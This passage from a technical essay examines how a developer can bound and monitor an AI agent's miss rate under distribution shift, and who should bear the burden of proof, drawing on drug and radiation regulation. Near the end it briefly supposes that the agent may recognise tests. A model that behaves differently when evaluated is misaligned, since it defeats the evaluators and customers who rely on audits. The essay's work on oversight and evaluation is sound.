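This gives the developer a good reason to compare learned features instead of raw inputs. The sorting model's four category probabilities always add up to 1, so they occupy only three dimensions. A blurred bound on them from 1,000 cases could be informative. The few hundred numbers in the preceding layer would probably give a bound close to 1 unless the noise were very wide.

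But the resulting certificate covers only the features. The inputs differ at least as much as the features do, and they can be any distance apart even when the features are close.

Closeness in the four probabilities would be enough for the miss rate if the correct labels depended on those probabilities in the same way in calibration and deployment. This assumption is stronger than ordinary covariate shift, because the correct label for each command might stay the same while the mix of commands behind a given set of probabilities changed, as in the earlier example of payments that the model cannot distinguish from web requests.

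### From a blurred bound to the miss rate

Even a bound on how far the scores of correct labels have shifted may not limit the change in the miss rate, and the developer can compute such a bound only with labels from deployment. In the earlier example, 10% of these scores move from 0.89 to 0.91, across the threshold of 0.90, which raises the miss rate by 10 points. The blurred distance between the old and new scores is only 0.008 with normal noise of width 0.1. With noise of width 0.01, it is 0.068, which is still less than the change in the miss rate. The Wasserstein distance, which Xu and colleagues use to limit the coverage gap, is only 0.002, because a tenth of the scores move by 0.02. The developer would therefore need a further assumption about how many scores can lie near the threshold.

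A developer can make the blurred bound transfer by leaving a safety margin around the threshold. Suppose the noise is uniform between −h and h, so that it never moves a score by more than h. If a deployed score is above t + 2h, its noisy version is above t + h. The probability of that event differs between deployment and calibration by at most the blurred distance. In calibration, a noisy score can be above t + h only if the original score was above t. Therefore

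Q(score > t + 2h) ≤ P(score > t) + TV_h(scores).

With t = 0.90 and h = 0.02, the developer would raise the threshold to 0.94. The prediction sets would then include every category with a probability of at least 6% instead of 10%, and the agent would stop more often to wait for a human. The miss rate in deployment would be at most the 5% from calibration plus the blurred distance. But with 1,000 labelled actions each from calibration and deployment, the upper bound on that distance is still at least 0.055.

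Without labels from deployment, the developer has to compare inputs or features and assume that labels depend on them as they did in calibration. The developer also has to assume that the probability of a miss changes little when noise moves a case. If the noise changes that probability by at most 2 percentage points on average in each source, the miss rate can change from calibration to deployment by at most the blurred distance plus 4 points. As with kernel equivalence tests, the developer would have to justify the 2-point limit.

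### Assumptions that restore a bound

If the densities of P and Q are smooth, blurring changes them little, so a bound on the blurred distance also limits the original distance. Hore and Barber show that the two distances differ by at most h/2 times the average size of the noise ξ times the combined steepness of the two densities, where a density's steepness is the integral of its absolute slope. For two standard normal distributions and normal noise, this is about 0.64h. In the earlier example, with h = 0.1 and a bound of 0.12 on the blurred distance, the bound on the original distance would be about 0.18. Other values of h give nearly the same bound or a worse one, because less noise increases the first term of U.

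The developer cannot confirm from the sample that the densities are smooth enough. Consider a flat density and the same density with a million evenly spaced ripples that rise to twice its height and fall to zero. The total variation distance between them is 0.32. A developer who knew the exact spacing of the ripples could easily detect them, but one who did not would get almost no indication of them from 1,000 cases. Donoho's asymmetry applies here too, since data can place a lower bound on a density's roughness but not an upper bound. *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* concludes that statisticians estimating curves have to impose restrictions, such as a smoothness condition, to get informative confidence bands.

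More properties are testable under a weaker definition of testing. Devroye and Lugosi (2002) require only that a procedure make finitely many mistakes as data accumulate, and they show that such a procedure can tell whether a density has a single peak, which appears to contradict Donoho. This guarantee is of little use to a developer with 1,000 actions, who cannot know whether the procedure has already made its last mistake.

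Smoothness is also implausible for the agent. Many users type exactly the same common commands, and the sorting model gives a repeated command the same probabilities each time, so the distribution of these probabilities has spikes instead of a smooth density. Because of these repeats, the developer can instead treat the data as categories. The two reasons behind the blurred bound also hold without noise, so the developer can get an upper bound by adding 0.055 to the total variation distance between the two samples' category frequencies. With ten equally common categories and P = Q, that distance is typically about 0.05, so the upper bound is about 0.11.

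This bound is valid for any number of categories but informative only if categories repeat. If each exact command text is a category and half of the old sample's commands do not appear in the new sample, the bound is at least 0.55. If the samples have no texts in common, the bound is 1, as we would expect from the impossibility theorem.

In *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support*, Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer (2020) study the related problem of how far a single sample is from its source. The developer adds up the square roots of the categories' observed frequencies, divides by √n, and adds 3 × √(ln(2/s)/(2n)). With confidence 1 − s, the result is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the sample and its source. The number of categories can be unknown or infinite. For 1,000 cases in ten equally common categories, the bound is about 0.23 with 95% confidence.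 If every case is in a category of its own, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible distance. Cohen and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor, so the obstacle is again the lack of repeats.

The developer can create a finite set of categories, so its finiteness, unlike smoothness, needs no evidence from the sample. For example, they might sort every command by the tool it uses and put anything unfamiliar under "other". The bound then holds without further assumptions about P and Q, but it covers only the category frequencies.

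## Testing the failure rate itself

The tests and certificates so far measure a distance between P and Q, and the developer then has to work out what it means for the miss rate. A developer who can label some deployed actions can skip this step. The miss rate is the probability that the correct label scores above the threshold, so the developer only needs to estimate that one probability.

### A binomial audit

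1. Before looking at any deployment labels, fix the model, the score, the threshold and the highest acceptable miss rate.
2. Draw L actions at random from the log of everything the agent did or proposed in some period, including the commands for which it stopped to wait for a human.
3. Have reviewers label these actions without seeing the prediction sets, and count the number j of sets that leave out the correct label.
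4. Find the miss rate u at which j or fewer misses would have probability s:

Σ C(L, i) uⁱ (1 − u)^(L − i) = s, summing over i from 0 to j,

where C(L, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of L. With s = 5%, this u is an exact 95% upper bound on the miss rate. If reviewers find 50 misses in 1,000 actions, for example, u is about 6.3%.

Like an equivalence test, the audit starts from the hypothesis that the miss rate is too high, and passes only if the data reject it. If the true rate is 5%, the audit needs about 910 labels to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 7%. With 914 labels, it passes if there are at most 51 misses. If payments made up 2% of actions, the true rate would be 6.9%, and the audit would pass about 6% of the time. The earlier two-sample test, with 1,000 actions in each sample, passed 75% of the time under the same shift.

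The table compares the audit with the equivalence test on the share of commands that contact a server. Both columns give the sample size for 80% power.

| Highest acceptable miss rate | Labelled deployed actions (true rate 5%) | Unlabelled actions on each side (P = Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 12,500 | 69,000 |
| 6% | 3,300 | 17,200 |
| 7% | 910 | 4,300 |
| 10% | 180 | 690 |

Labels cost more than log entries, so the audit may not be cheaper. But the audit covers every kind of shift, while the equivalence test supports a claim about the miss rate only if the payments are the only thing that can shift.

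In the strict variant, the developer needs about 30,000 labelled actions with no misses to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Even if the true rate were half that, the chance of finding no misses would be only 22%. If the true rate equals the permitted rate, showing that it is less than double the permitted rate takes about 97,000 labels and allows up to 12 misses. That is a lot of labelling, but far less data than the 190 million actions on each side that the equivalence test required.

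The audit measures the miss rate of the threshold in use. Even on P, that rate varies between calibration samples, by about 0.7 percentage points here. If a sample produced a threshold with a true miss rate of 5.7%, the 914-label audit would pass less than half the time, even though nothing had shifted. Averaged over calibration samples, the audit passes about three times in four when P = Q. A failed audit therefore gives the developer a reason not to rely on the threshold, but it doesn't show that the distributions differ.

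### Why this works, and what it assumes

The audit records only whether each labelled action's prediction set contained the correct label. For a given sample size, the distribution of the number of misses depends only on the miss rate, so the number of features per action doesn't matter. The impossibility theorem for total variation distance doesn't apply, because the developer needs a bound for one event chosen in advance, not for every possible event.

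An audit still works under conditional shift because reviewers apply the current labelling rules. If the company had rewritten its risk policy, the miss rate would be 14.5%, so an audit of 914 actions would find about 133 misses on average and would almost never pass.

The audit still assumes that the sample is random, so reviewing only the actions that customers complained about, or only those from a few cooperative customers, would not give a valid bound. If actions are selected individually and each has the same chance of selection, the bound holds for the share of misses in the log even when actions within a session are similar. Selecting whole sessions at random would require a different calculation.

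The labels must also be correct. Suppose the true miss rate is 7%, but reviewers overlook a fifth of the misses because the model's mistakes look plausible to them. The apparent rate is then 5.6%, and the audit passes about half the time instead of 5% of the time. In the strict variant, which allows no misses, a single false report of a miss among 30,000 labels makes the audit fail.

Finally, the bound covers only the period from which the sample came. Applying it to next month's actions assumes that the miss rate will stay about the same, but a new payment service or risk policy could change the rate soon after the audit.

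### The recalibration objection

Someone may object that a developer with labels from deployment doesn't need to show that deployment matches calibration, because the developer could compute a new threshold from those labels and discard the calibration labels.

The objection is largely right. With 914 labelled deployment actions, the developer can set the threshold at the 863rd lowest score, leaving 51 scores above it. The binomial calculation used in the audit gives at most a 5% chance that this threshold's true miss rate exceeds 7%. Recalibration therefore always produces an acceptable threshold, whereas the old threshold may fail its audit. The developer can also keep the old threshold if it passes and otherwise raise it to the 863rd score. This adds no risk of error, because the old threshold passes exactly when it is at least as high as the 863rd score.

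But a new threshold computed from March's actions is valid in April only if April's actions resemble March's. The developer has replaced the claim that P matches Q with a claim that Q will stay the same. The new claim may be easier to defend over a short interval, but it is still about data nobody has seen yet. The developer also cannot recalibrate before release, because there are no deployment labels then. In the strict variant, a new finite threshold requires at least 9,999 deployment labels.

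Gibbs and Candès recalibrate after every label. They tested their method on forecasts of stock-market volatility, with intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. For shares of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, a fixed error level failed badly during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed close to its target when averaged over two-year windows. But the method's guarantee covers only the long run, so many misses could come together just after a change, when the agent is running new kinds of commands.

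Recalibration may also be possible with less information. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) classify the recorded movements of systems such as robots, and reweight the old calibration cases using a limited, possibly biased sample from deployment. The covariate shift assumption is plausible there because a label depends only on whether the movement satisfies a logical formula. It may not hold for an agent's commands, because their labels can depend on facts outside the command, such as whether the company keeps backups.

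### Monitoring the miss rate over time

A developer will probably want to repeat the audit as labels arrive, but an ordinary confidence bound is valid for only one look at the data. In a simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed that the error rate of a standard 10% bound quickly rose above 10% when they recomputed the bound as data came in. They instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability.

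1. Choose a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Its average is the risk.
2. From labelled calibration cases not used to set the threshold, compute an upper confidence bound on the risk under P.
3. As deployment labels arrive, keep updating a lower bound on the risk in deployment, using a confidence sequence.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance fixed in advance.

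If the error probabilities in steps 2 and 3 add up to 5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, whatever form the shift takes. The labels can arrive late or in batches. Unlike conformal test martingales, this monitor does not react to changes that leave the risk the same.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the method on prediction sets for CIFAR-10 photographs, with a permitted miss rate of 10% and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. They added fog to the images at three intensities, and only the thickest fog consistently raised the miss rate enough to trigger the alarm. With a permitted miss rate of 5%, the sets were larger and fog raised the miss rate less. In another experiment, on handwritten digits, moving the digit was the most harmful change, although it looks like the mildest one to a person.

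The monitor is designed to be conservative about raising alarms. In one simulation with a 5-point tolerance, the upper bound on calibration risk from 1,000 cases was about 2.5 points above the estimate, so the alarm went off only if the lower bound on deployment risk was about 7.5 points above that estimate.

When the distribution drifts, the monitor tracks the average risk since release, which can hide a recent change. Suppose the company rewrites its risk policy after 10,000 actions, and the miss rate jumps from 5% to 14.5%. With a tolerance of 2 points, the average since release doesn't exceed 7% until about 2,700 actions later. By then the agent has made about 390 more misses, compared with 135 at the old rate, and the monitor needs still more data to confirm the rise. To remedy this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step. This guarantees that false alarms come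 at least 1/s steps apart on average. At s = 5% that is only 20 steps, so s has to be much smaller. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) considers the same problem and finds that the expected delay depends inversely on how much the risk has risen, so the mildest harmful shifts take longest to detect.

As with the earlier monitors, a year without an alarm is only a failure to reject the null hypothesis. But a confidence sequence can also give an upper bound on the deployment risk, and a developer who wants evidence for a safety case should report that bound.

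### Monitoring with few labels or none

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels by letting another model label most of the cases. They correct its mistakes with a few human labels:

estimated risk = average loss on the unlabelled cases by the model's labels + (average loss on the labelled cases by human labels − average loss on those same cases by the model's labels).

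Suppose a language model's labels give a miss rate of 8% on 15,000 of the agent's actions that humans haven't labelled. On 1,000 actions that humans have labelled, the model's labels give 9% and the human labels give 6%. The corrected estimate is 8% + (6% − 9%) = 5%. This estimate is right on average however bad the model is, because the model's bias is the same in both of its averages and cancels out. A good model reduces the random error, so the alarm comes sooner.

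In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, each step supplied one human label and 15 unlabelled cases. On gradually degrading images, the risk crossed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the human labels did so at about step 800. For a language model answering questions, the risk crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. The new monitor's alarms were only modestly earlier, and the total false-alarm limit was 25%, much looser than the 5% used here. They also ran a monitor with no human labels on the images, and it raised no alarm in the period they studied.

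Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, use no deployment labels. They train a second model to predict the size of the main model's errors, then use labelled calibration data to choose a cutoff above which the prediction usually indicates a large error. In deployment, they track the share of inputs whose predicted error is above the cutoff and raise an alarm if it grows too much.

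To limit false alarms, Amoukou and colleagues have to assume that inputs the second model wrongly flags are no more common in deployment than in calibration. A large rise in flags then implies a rise in real errors. They don't claim that the assumption always holds exactly, but found only small violations in realistic settings. They tested the approach on four tables of data on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. They removed most or all examples of certain groups from the main model's training data, then gradually reintroduced those groups in deployment. The second model explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but usually no more than a quarter of its flags were wrong. It flagged 40% to 90% of the large errors.

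This is useful when a model does badly on identifiable groups. But the assumption limits only false alarms and does not ensure that the monitor will detect harm. After the change of risk policy, for example, the second model would flag the same share of commands as before. Zhang and colleagues object that the assumptions behind label-free monitors are hard to validate, and checking them properly would require the labels that these monitors are meant to avoid.

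### Allowing for a shift of a stated size

A developer can instead set the threshold to allow for a shift. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) choose a threshold that keeps the miss rate at about alpha for every deployment distribution within a stated distance of P. They measure distance with f-divergences, which are based on how much more or less common each outcome has become. The worst-case threshold is a higher quantile of the calibration scores than usual. The quantile level depends on the chosen f-divergence, the assumed distance and alpha, but not on P.

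The calculation is simplest for total variation distance. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) uses this distance to check whether a running machine will satisfy its safety requirements. A shift of distance theta can raise the miss rate by at most theta, so the developer sets the threshold as if the permitted rate were alpha − theta. With alpha = 5% and theta = 2%, that rate is 3%, and the threshold moves from the 951st to the 971st of the 1,000 scores. If payments then make up 2% of actions and the sets miss all of them, the overall miss rate is 0.98 × 3% + 2% ≈ 4.9%.

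This makes the sets larger. As the assumed distance theta approaches alpha, the threshold rises toward the highest score. Once theta reaches alpha, the threshold is infinite and every set contains every category. To avoid this in the strict variant, theta has to be below 1 in 10,000.

With the chi-squared divergence, another member of the family, the threshold can stay finite for larger shifts. If the sets contain the correct label with probability b under P, a shift of size rho can reduce that probability to no less than b − √(2 × rho × b(1 − b)), so the possible loss shrinks as b approaches 1. With rho = 0.004, to keep the miss rate at 5% in deployment, the developer would aim for 3.4% in calibration. To keep it at 1 in 10,000, the developer would aim for about 1.2 in a million, which requires more than 800,000 labelled actions.

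All this protects the developer only if the real shift is no larger than the assumed one. If the developer allows for 2% and payments make up 5% of actions, the miss rate is 0.95 × 3% + 5% = 7.9%. Assuming no shift is hardly safer. In a study cited by Cauchois and colleagues, Recht and others built new test sets for two standard image collections by following the original procedures. Published models lost 3% to 15% of their accuracy on one collection and more than 11% on the other. Cauchois and colleagues propose a way to estimate the expected shift, but call it heuristic. Gibbs and Candès point out that the developer in this setting has no deployment data from which to estimate the shift.

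In one example, Zhao and colleagues predicted the height of a simulated F-16 and allowed a failure rate of 20%. The calibration and test flights differed only in the amount of random noise. From 1,000 flights of each kind, they estimated a total variation distance of 0.142 between the scores, so they had to set the threshold for a failure rate of only 5.8% in calibration. The adjusted method reached the desired 80% coverage, but the unadjusted one did not. In another example, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a box, and they shifted the box's range of starting positions by a centimetre in each of two directions. The estimated distance was 0.051 for one version of the method and 0.076 for two others.

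They made these estimates to validate the algorithms, and they suggest treating the assumed distance as a tuning parameter in practice. That is not enough for a safety case. The estimates came from test flights and arm movements whose outcomes were known, and a developer who knew the outcomes from deployment could count the failures directly or recalibrate instead. The estimates are also not upper confidence bounds, and for continuous scores no useful upper confidence bound exists without further assumptions.

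The developer can get an upper bound on the distance by sorting the scores into a few fixed bins, with the threshold as one of the bin edges. But with 1,000 labelled actions each from calibration and deployment, that bound is at least 5.5%. This exceeds the permitted miss rate, so the adjusted threshold would be infinite. Showing that the distance is at most 2% would take more than 7,500 labelled actions from each, while the audit needs about 910 from deployment alone to show that the miss rate is below 7%.

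## Who should carry the burden of proof

An equivalence test or an audit usually needs more data or more labels than an ordinary two-sample test, so a developer who is free to choose has a reason to run the two-sample test. Anyone who relies on the result, such as a regulator or a large customer, therefore has to decide which party inconclusive data should count against.

The choice of null hypothesis determines who carries the burden of proof. If the null is that P = Q, the developer passes when the data are inconclusive, so a regulator may release the agent because the test missed a harmful shift. If the null is that P and Q differ by at least the margin theta, the developer fails on the same data, so the regulator may withhold the agent because the developer could not prove a real match.

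The table gives the probability of each mistake for tests on the share of commands that contact an outside server. In the middle column, payments make up 5% of deployed actions, so the miss rate is 9.8%. In the last column, nothing has changed, and the equivalence margin is 2 percentage points.

| Actions on each side | Ordinary test passes despite the payments | Equivalence test fails although P = Q |
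|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | almost always |
| 250 | 66% | almost always |
| 1,000 | 13% | almost always |
| 3,850 | almost never | 20% |
| 10,000 | almost never | 0.2% |

These mistakes harm different people. A false match harms customers whose files or money the agent handles, because the prediction sets omit the correct label about 48 more times per 1,000 actions than the guarantee allows. After a false mismatch, the developer loses revenue and customers keep approving by hand commands that the agent could have handled.

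With an ordinary test, the developer chooses the sample size but the customers bear the risk. A developer who collects 100 actions instead of 1,000 saves money and is also more likely to pass if deployment doesn't match calibration. With an equivalence test, collecting fewer actions makes the developer less likely to pass.

An equivalence test creates a different incentive, to retest until one attempt passes. An agent whose shift is exactly at the margin has up to a 5% chance of passing each time, and so up to about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. A regulator who accepts equivalence tests needs to know about the failed attempts too.

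### Drug approval

Drug regulators faced this choice decades ago, and for copies of medicines Schuirmann's two one-sided tests took the place of the power approach.

The same principle later entered the general rules for clinical trials. ICH E9, an international guideline on trial statistics published in the United States in the Federal Register (1998), calls it "inappropriate" to conclude that two treatments are equivalent because a test found no significant difference. In the trial protocol, the company must state that it intends to show equivalence and specify the largest difference that would be clinically acceptable. It must also justify that margin on clinical grounds. *Establishing Equivalence or Non-Inferiority in Clinical Trials*, a tutorial for doctors, likewise calls it inadmissible to infer equivalence from a non-significant result.

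The guideline's conventional limits are at most 5% for the probability of a type I error and 10% to 20% for that of a type II error. In an equivalence trial, a type I error means approving a treatment that is not equivalent, which harms patients. A type II error means failing to show equivalence when it exists, which harms the company. According to the guideline, the company has its own interest in keeping the probability of a type II error low. It can do so by recruiting more patients.

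A developer who cites a passed ordinary test reverses this arrangement. The 5% limit then applies to the developer's risk of a false alarm, and the customers bear the 10% to 20% risk that the test missed a real shift. If the developer hasn't calculated the test's power, the customers' risk has no set limit.

Reversing the null hypothesis protects against scarce data but not against bad data. According to the guideline, many flaws in a trial's design or conduct make two treatments look more alike. For example, patients who stop taking their assigned drug tend to have similar results whichever drug it was. Such flaws usually make it harder for a company to show that its drug is better than another, but they make it easier to show that the two are equivalent.

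Poor logging could have the same effect in the agent example. Suppose payments make up 5% of actions, but the log loses two thirds of them because the payment service keeps separate records. The logged share of commands that contact a server is 11.6% instead of 14.5%. With a margin of 2 percentage points and 100,000 actions on each side, the equivalence test passes about 94% of the time, although the miss rate is 9.8%. Collecting more data from the same log would only make a pass more likely.

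### Radiation surveys

Regulators of radioactive sites have considered both null hypotheses in detail. The *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)* (2026), which America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote with three other federal agencies, describes how to show that soil and buildings meet a limit on radioactive material. Surveyors face a problem like the developer's because they must judge a whole site from a limited number of measurements.

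In Scenario A, the manual's traditional approach, the null hypothesis is that the average concentration is above the limit, so the owner can release the site only if the measurements reject that hypothesis. While drafting the current revision, the agencies proposed adding Scenario B, in which the site counts as clean until the measurements show otherwise. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2021) explained that this gave owners a way to comply where the rules allow no added radioactivity.

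Under such rules, the requirement in Scenario A is impossible to meet. The number of measurements needed depends on the gap between the limit and the concentration the owner expects, divided by the spread of the measurements. As the limit approaches zero, so does this gap, and the required number grows without bound. For the same reason, no finite sample can show that P and Q are exactly equal.

The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Review of Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual, Revision 2* (2022) accepted Scenario B only where Scenario A is infeasible. It also agreed that owners who use Scenario B must carry out a power analysis after the survey. They must compare the measurements' actual spread with the planned spread and show that the survey could have detected a site that should not pass. If the spread is twice what was planned, the survey needed roughly four times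 as many measurements. This analysis differs from the "observed power" that Hoenig and Heisey criticised because the difference to be detected is fixed in advance and only the spread comes from the data.

The Board wanted the agencies to retract the idea that Scenario B shifts the burden of proof from the owner to the regulator. In its view, the owner still has to use the power analysis to show that the data strongly support a clean site. It also pointed out that switching scenarios alone does not make a survey feasible. The agencies still have to name a concentration above zero that the survey must be able to detect, just as the agent's developer has to name a margin.

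The Board noted that if both scenarios use that concentration and the same lower one, switching between them mainly exchanges the two types of error. A regulator who limited both errors to 5% would therefore make almost the same decisions under either null hypothesis. The choice matters most when the regulator limits only one error, or when the survey falls short of its plan. EPA (2015), in guidance on releasing materials and equipment, explains that inadequate power makes clean items more likely to be held back under Scenario A and contaminated items more likely to be released under Scenario B.

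Surveyors can also choose a test with good power against the wrong kind of contamination. The main test under Scenario B is for a shift in the median, but health risk depends on the average, which a small, highly contaminated patch can raise while barely changing the median. The draft manual therefore added a test sensitive to the highest readings. The Board considered this reasonable but objected that the draft contained no power calculations for it. Payments pose a similar problem for the agent, because a test on typical commands may have little power to detect a few costly ones.

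The draft also had to allow for natural background radiation, which differs from place to place. It let a site exceed the background by three standard deviations of the variation between clean areas. The Board found this too permissive. If the variation follows a bell curve, only 0.13% of clean areas would be that far above average, so the Board suggested considering 1.3 standard deviations, which about 10% of clean areas would exceed. A developer might similarly base the margin theta on the usual differences between weeks. Customers would then know how unusual a difference would have to be before the developer reacted, but not how many extra misses that difference could cause.

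EPA's radiation manual, *MARSSIM, Revision 1* (2000), is more useful as a model for the order of work. In it, planners first set limits on decision errors, then use those limits to determine how much data they need and of what quality. A developer who starts with the 1,000 actions already in the log reverses this order.

American water regulators have also borrowed the drug regulators' approach. According to the California Water Boards' *Synopsis of Peer Review of TST Approach*, 50 experts on toxic wastewater concluded in 1995 that equivalence testing had many advantages over ordinary tests and deserved further study. EPA's *Test of Significant Toxicity Technical Document* (2010) later provided the technical basis for using such a test in discharge permits. Under this test, a factory with harmless wastewater can improve its chance of passing by paying for more precise measurements.

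### What rules for AI ask

Rules for AI address the same concern in much less statistical detail. A concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on machine learning that assists or works with people in aviation lists the completeness and representativeness of data sets among the main challenges. EASA describes the paper as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance, but may refer to it in individual certification projects until formal rules are in place.

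EASA also worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software, on a neural network that spots other aircraft. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe inputs fitting the distribution identified during development as "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteed performance on new data. They assign this check to monitoring during flight, so the operator's system has to keep checking, and the absence of complaints would not be enough. However, the report is not binding, and its disclaimer warns applicants not to base any expectations about certification on it. Neither document can therefore oblige a developer to use a particular test, margin or power.

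Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 10 will require the data for training, validating and testing such systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and to take account of the setting where people will use the system. The article does not name a test, a margin or a required power. A developer could read "sufficiently" as requiring any difference to fall within an equivalence margin, or as permission to cite a non-significant difference as evidence that the data are representative.

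For the most capable AI models, a safety case in principle puts the burden of proof on the developer. But if a reviewer accepts passing an ordinary test as evidence that deployment matches calibration (P = Q), anyone who doubts this has to produce evidence against it. Kaur's minimum requirements would prevent this because they include adequate statistical power, but no developer has to follow them.

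### The case for making the developer prove a match

The developer controls the logs, decides how many actions to label and earns money from the release. Customers can do very little about a sample that is too small. It seems fair to put the burden of proof on the party that can reduce the uncertainty, and the drug rules show that an industry can operate under such a rule. *Establishing Equivalence or Non-Inferiority in Clinical Trials* cites an extrapolation from American data in which equivalence trials accounted for as many as 78% of drug approvals in 2008.

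A rule that required developers to put a useful upper limit on the total variation distance between calibration and deployment would ban every system with continuous data, because no sample of such data can provide that limit without assumptions. Drug companies don't have to prove that two medicines are identical in every respect, only that a few specified quantities are close enough. The developer can do the same with the miss rate by running the 910-label audit.

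Delay is a more serious drawback. At five minutes per action, one reviewer would need about two working weeks to produce 910 labels and about four years to produce the 97,000 in the strict variant of the example. The agent may also be better than what it would replace. If the customers' own staff misjudge the risk of 12% of commands, keeping the agent out because its miss rate might be 9.8% does not protect anyone.

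The developer could still release the agent without the guarantee and have a human approve every command. Those decisions would supply labeled deployment data, which do not exist before release. However, people who approve hundreds of commands a day may stop reading them carefully, which would make the labels unreliable. Customers may also ask for riskier work once the agent acts alone, so the audit would have to continue after human approval ends.

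### The case for making the challenger prove a difference

Two sources of real data always differ in some way, and a critic can always think of another difference that the developer hasn't ruled out. If any suspicion could hold back a release, a competitor could delay the agent indefinitely with almost no effort. Requiring the critic to name a difference and explain how it raises the miss rate prevents this.

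It also tends to produce better tests. If a critic says "your customers have just connected a payment service", the developer knows to search for the service's name. With the same 1,000 actions, that search raises the power to detect a shift to 2% payments from 25% to more than 99.9%, a larger gain than thousands of extra log entries would give.

The critic usually has no deployment data. An outsider who persuades a few customers to share 250 actions would miss the shift two times in three, even if payments made up 5% of deployment actions. If the critic had to carry the burden of proof, the developer, who has the full log, would have a reason to share as little of it as possible, because every missing action makes the critic's task harder.

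Common-law courts deal with a similar problem by separating the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. A regulator could likewise require the developer to hand over a random sample of the log, but leave the critic to show a relevant difference. If the developer refused or had kept no log, the critic would win. This would make the rule much fairer, but a harmful shift that no critic had thought of would still pass.

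### Letting the burden rise with the harm

A third possibility is to demand more evidence where a false match would do more damage. The ICH guideline leaves some room for this by letting the choice of type I error rate depend on the prior plausibility of the hypothesis and the desired impact of the results. A procedure as strict as drug approval might be justified when an error could delete a customer database, but hardly when the command is read-only.

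The likelihood ratios from earlier sections can quantify this idea. Suppose wrongly releasing the agent is c times as bad as wrongly withholding it, and the only shift of concern is one in which payments make up 2% of actions. Release is then worthwhile on average only if the odds of that shift are below 1 to c. If the shift had a 20% probability before the test, its odds were 1 to 4, so a pass has to be at least c/4 times as likely without the shift as with it. The table gives the sample sizes at which a pass on the ordinary test of server contacts meets this threshold.

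| Cost of a false match relative to a false mismatch | Required likelihood ratio | Actions on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 | 3,100 |
| 100 times | 25 | 8,400 |
| 10,000 times | 2,500 | 17,000 |

The stakes rise a thousandfold from the first row to the last, but the sample grows less than sixfold, so greater confidence about a shift of fixed size takes a fairly modest increase in sample size. Similarly, raising an audit's confidence from 95% to 99.9% with the limit at 7% increases the number of labels from about 910 to about 2,300. Lowering the limit to 6% at 95% confidence takes 3,300. The strict variant, where the limit is a tiny miss rate, takes far more labels. A regulator can therefore be quite free to demand high confidence, but should think hard before tightening the margin.

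The kind of evidence required should also depend on severity. If one harmful shift in ten leaves the inputs unchanged, no test on inputs can give a likelihood ratio above 10. That is enough for the first row of the table, but the second row requires 25, which no amount of unlabelled data can provide. For an agent that can delete databases, the developer would need labels from deployment, or separate evidence that the labelling rules and the customers' backups have not changed.

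This approach requires someone to estimate the harm from errors and the starting probability, and a developer will be inclined to choose low numbers for both. Still, an ordinary test at the 5% level also contains a judgement about harm, and an odd one, since it strictly limits false alarms but sets no limit on missed shifts. It seems better to state the relative harm of the two errors and argue about that. The most defensible rule is probably to make the developer prove an acceptable miss rate wherever a miss can do lasting damage. For minor, reversible mistakes, a critic with access to the logs could reasonably carry the burden of proof.

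### Letting somebody else choose the test

None of these rules works well if the developer also chooses what to test. Suppose payments have the same average length as other commands. An equivalence test on average command length with a very narrow margin would then pass with enough data, even if payments made up a fifth of all actions. The developer would have met the burden of proof for a claim that has nothing to do with the miss rate.

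An independent evaluator, rather than the developer, could choose the features, the margin and the sample size. The process that EASA and Daedalean developed for neural networks already ends with an independent check that the team used the data correctly and that the data meet the representativeness requirements. For the agent, the evaluator should make these choices before seeing the deployment sample, and the developer should learn of them only after the log for that period is complete. A developer who knows the features in advance could limit the logged period to customers who match the calibration data on those features.

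The evaluator also needs rules, such as fixing the list of features beforehand and correcting for how many it contains. Cima and colleagues similarly warn that teams must carefully control the evaluation of several models on the same test data for the performance guarantees to stay valid.

The evaluator can borrow a further safeguard from drug trials. An equivalence trial's own result cannot show that the trial would have detected a real difference, so the guideline in the Federal Register mentions adding a placebo group. If the trial can distinguish the established drug from the placebo, its failure to find a difference between the two drugs is stronger evidence that they are equivalent. The evaluator can similarly mix payments into 2% of a sample in secret and check whether the test detects them. If it does so in 20 out of 20 independent samples, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence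 that the test's power to detect payments at that rate is at least 86%.

The strength of this evidence depends on what the evaluator can access. An evaluator who receives only the developer's report can check the arithmetic. An evaluator who receives a sample the developer selected can run a better test but cannot know which actions are missing. An evaluator inside the company who can sample the full log could run the audit, have independent reviewers label the actions, and look for records missing from the log. If the model may recognise tests, the evaluator would also need everything the agent read, because the difference between calibration and deployment may be in a file rather than in the command. Customers may object to strangers reading their files, but the evaluator could work on the company's computers and take away only the counts.

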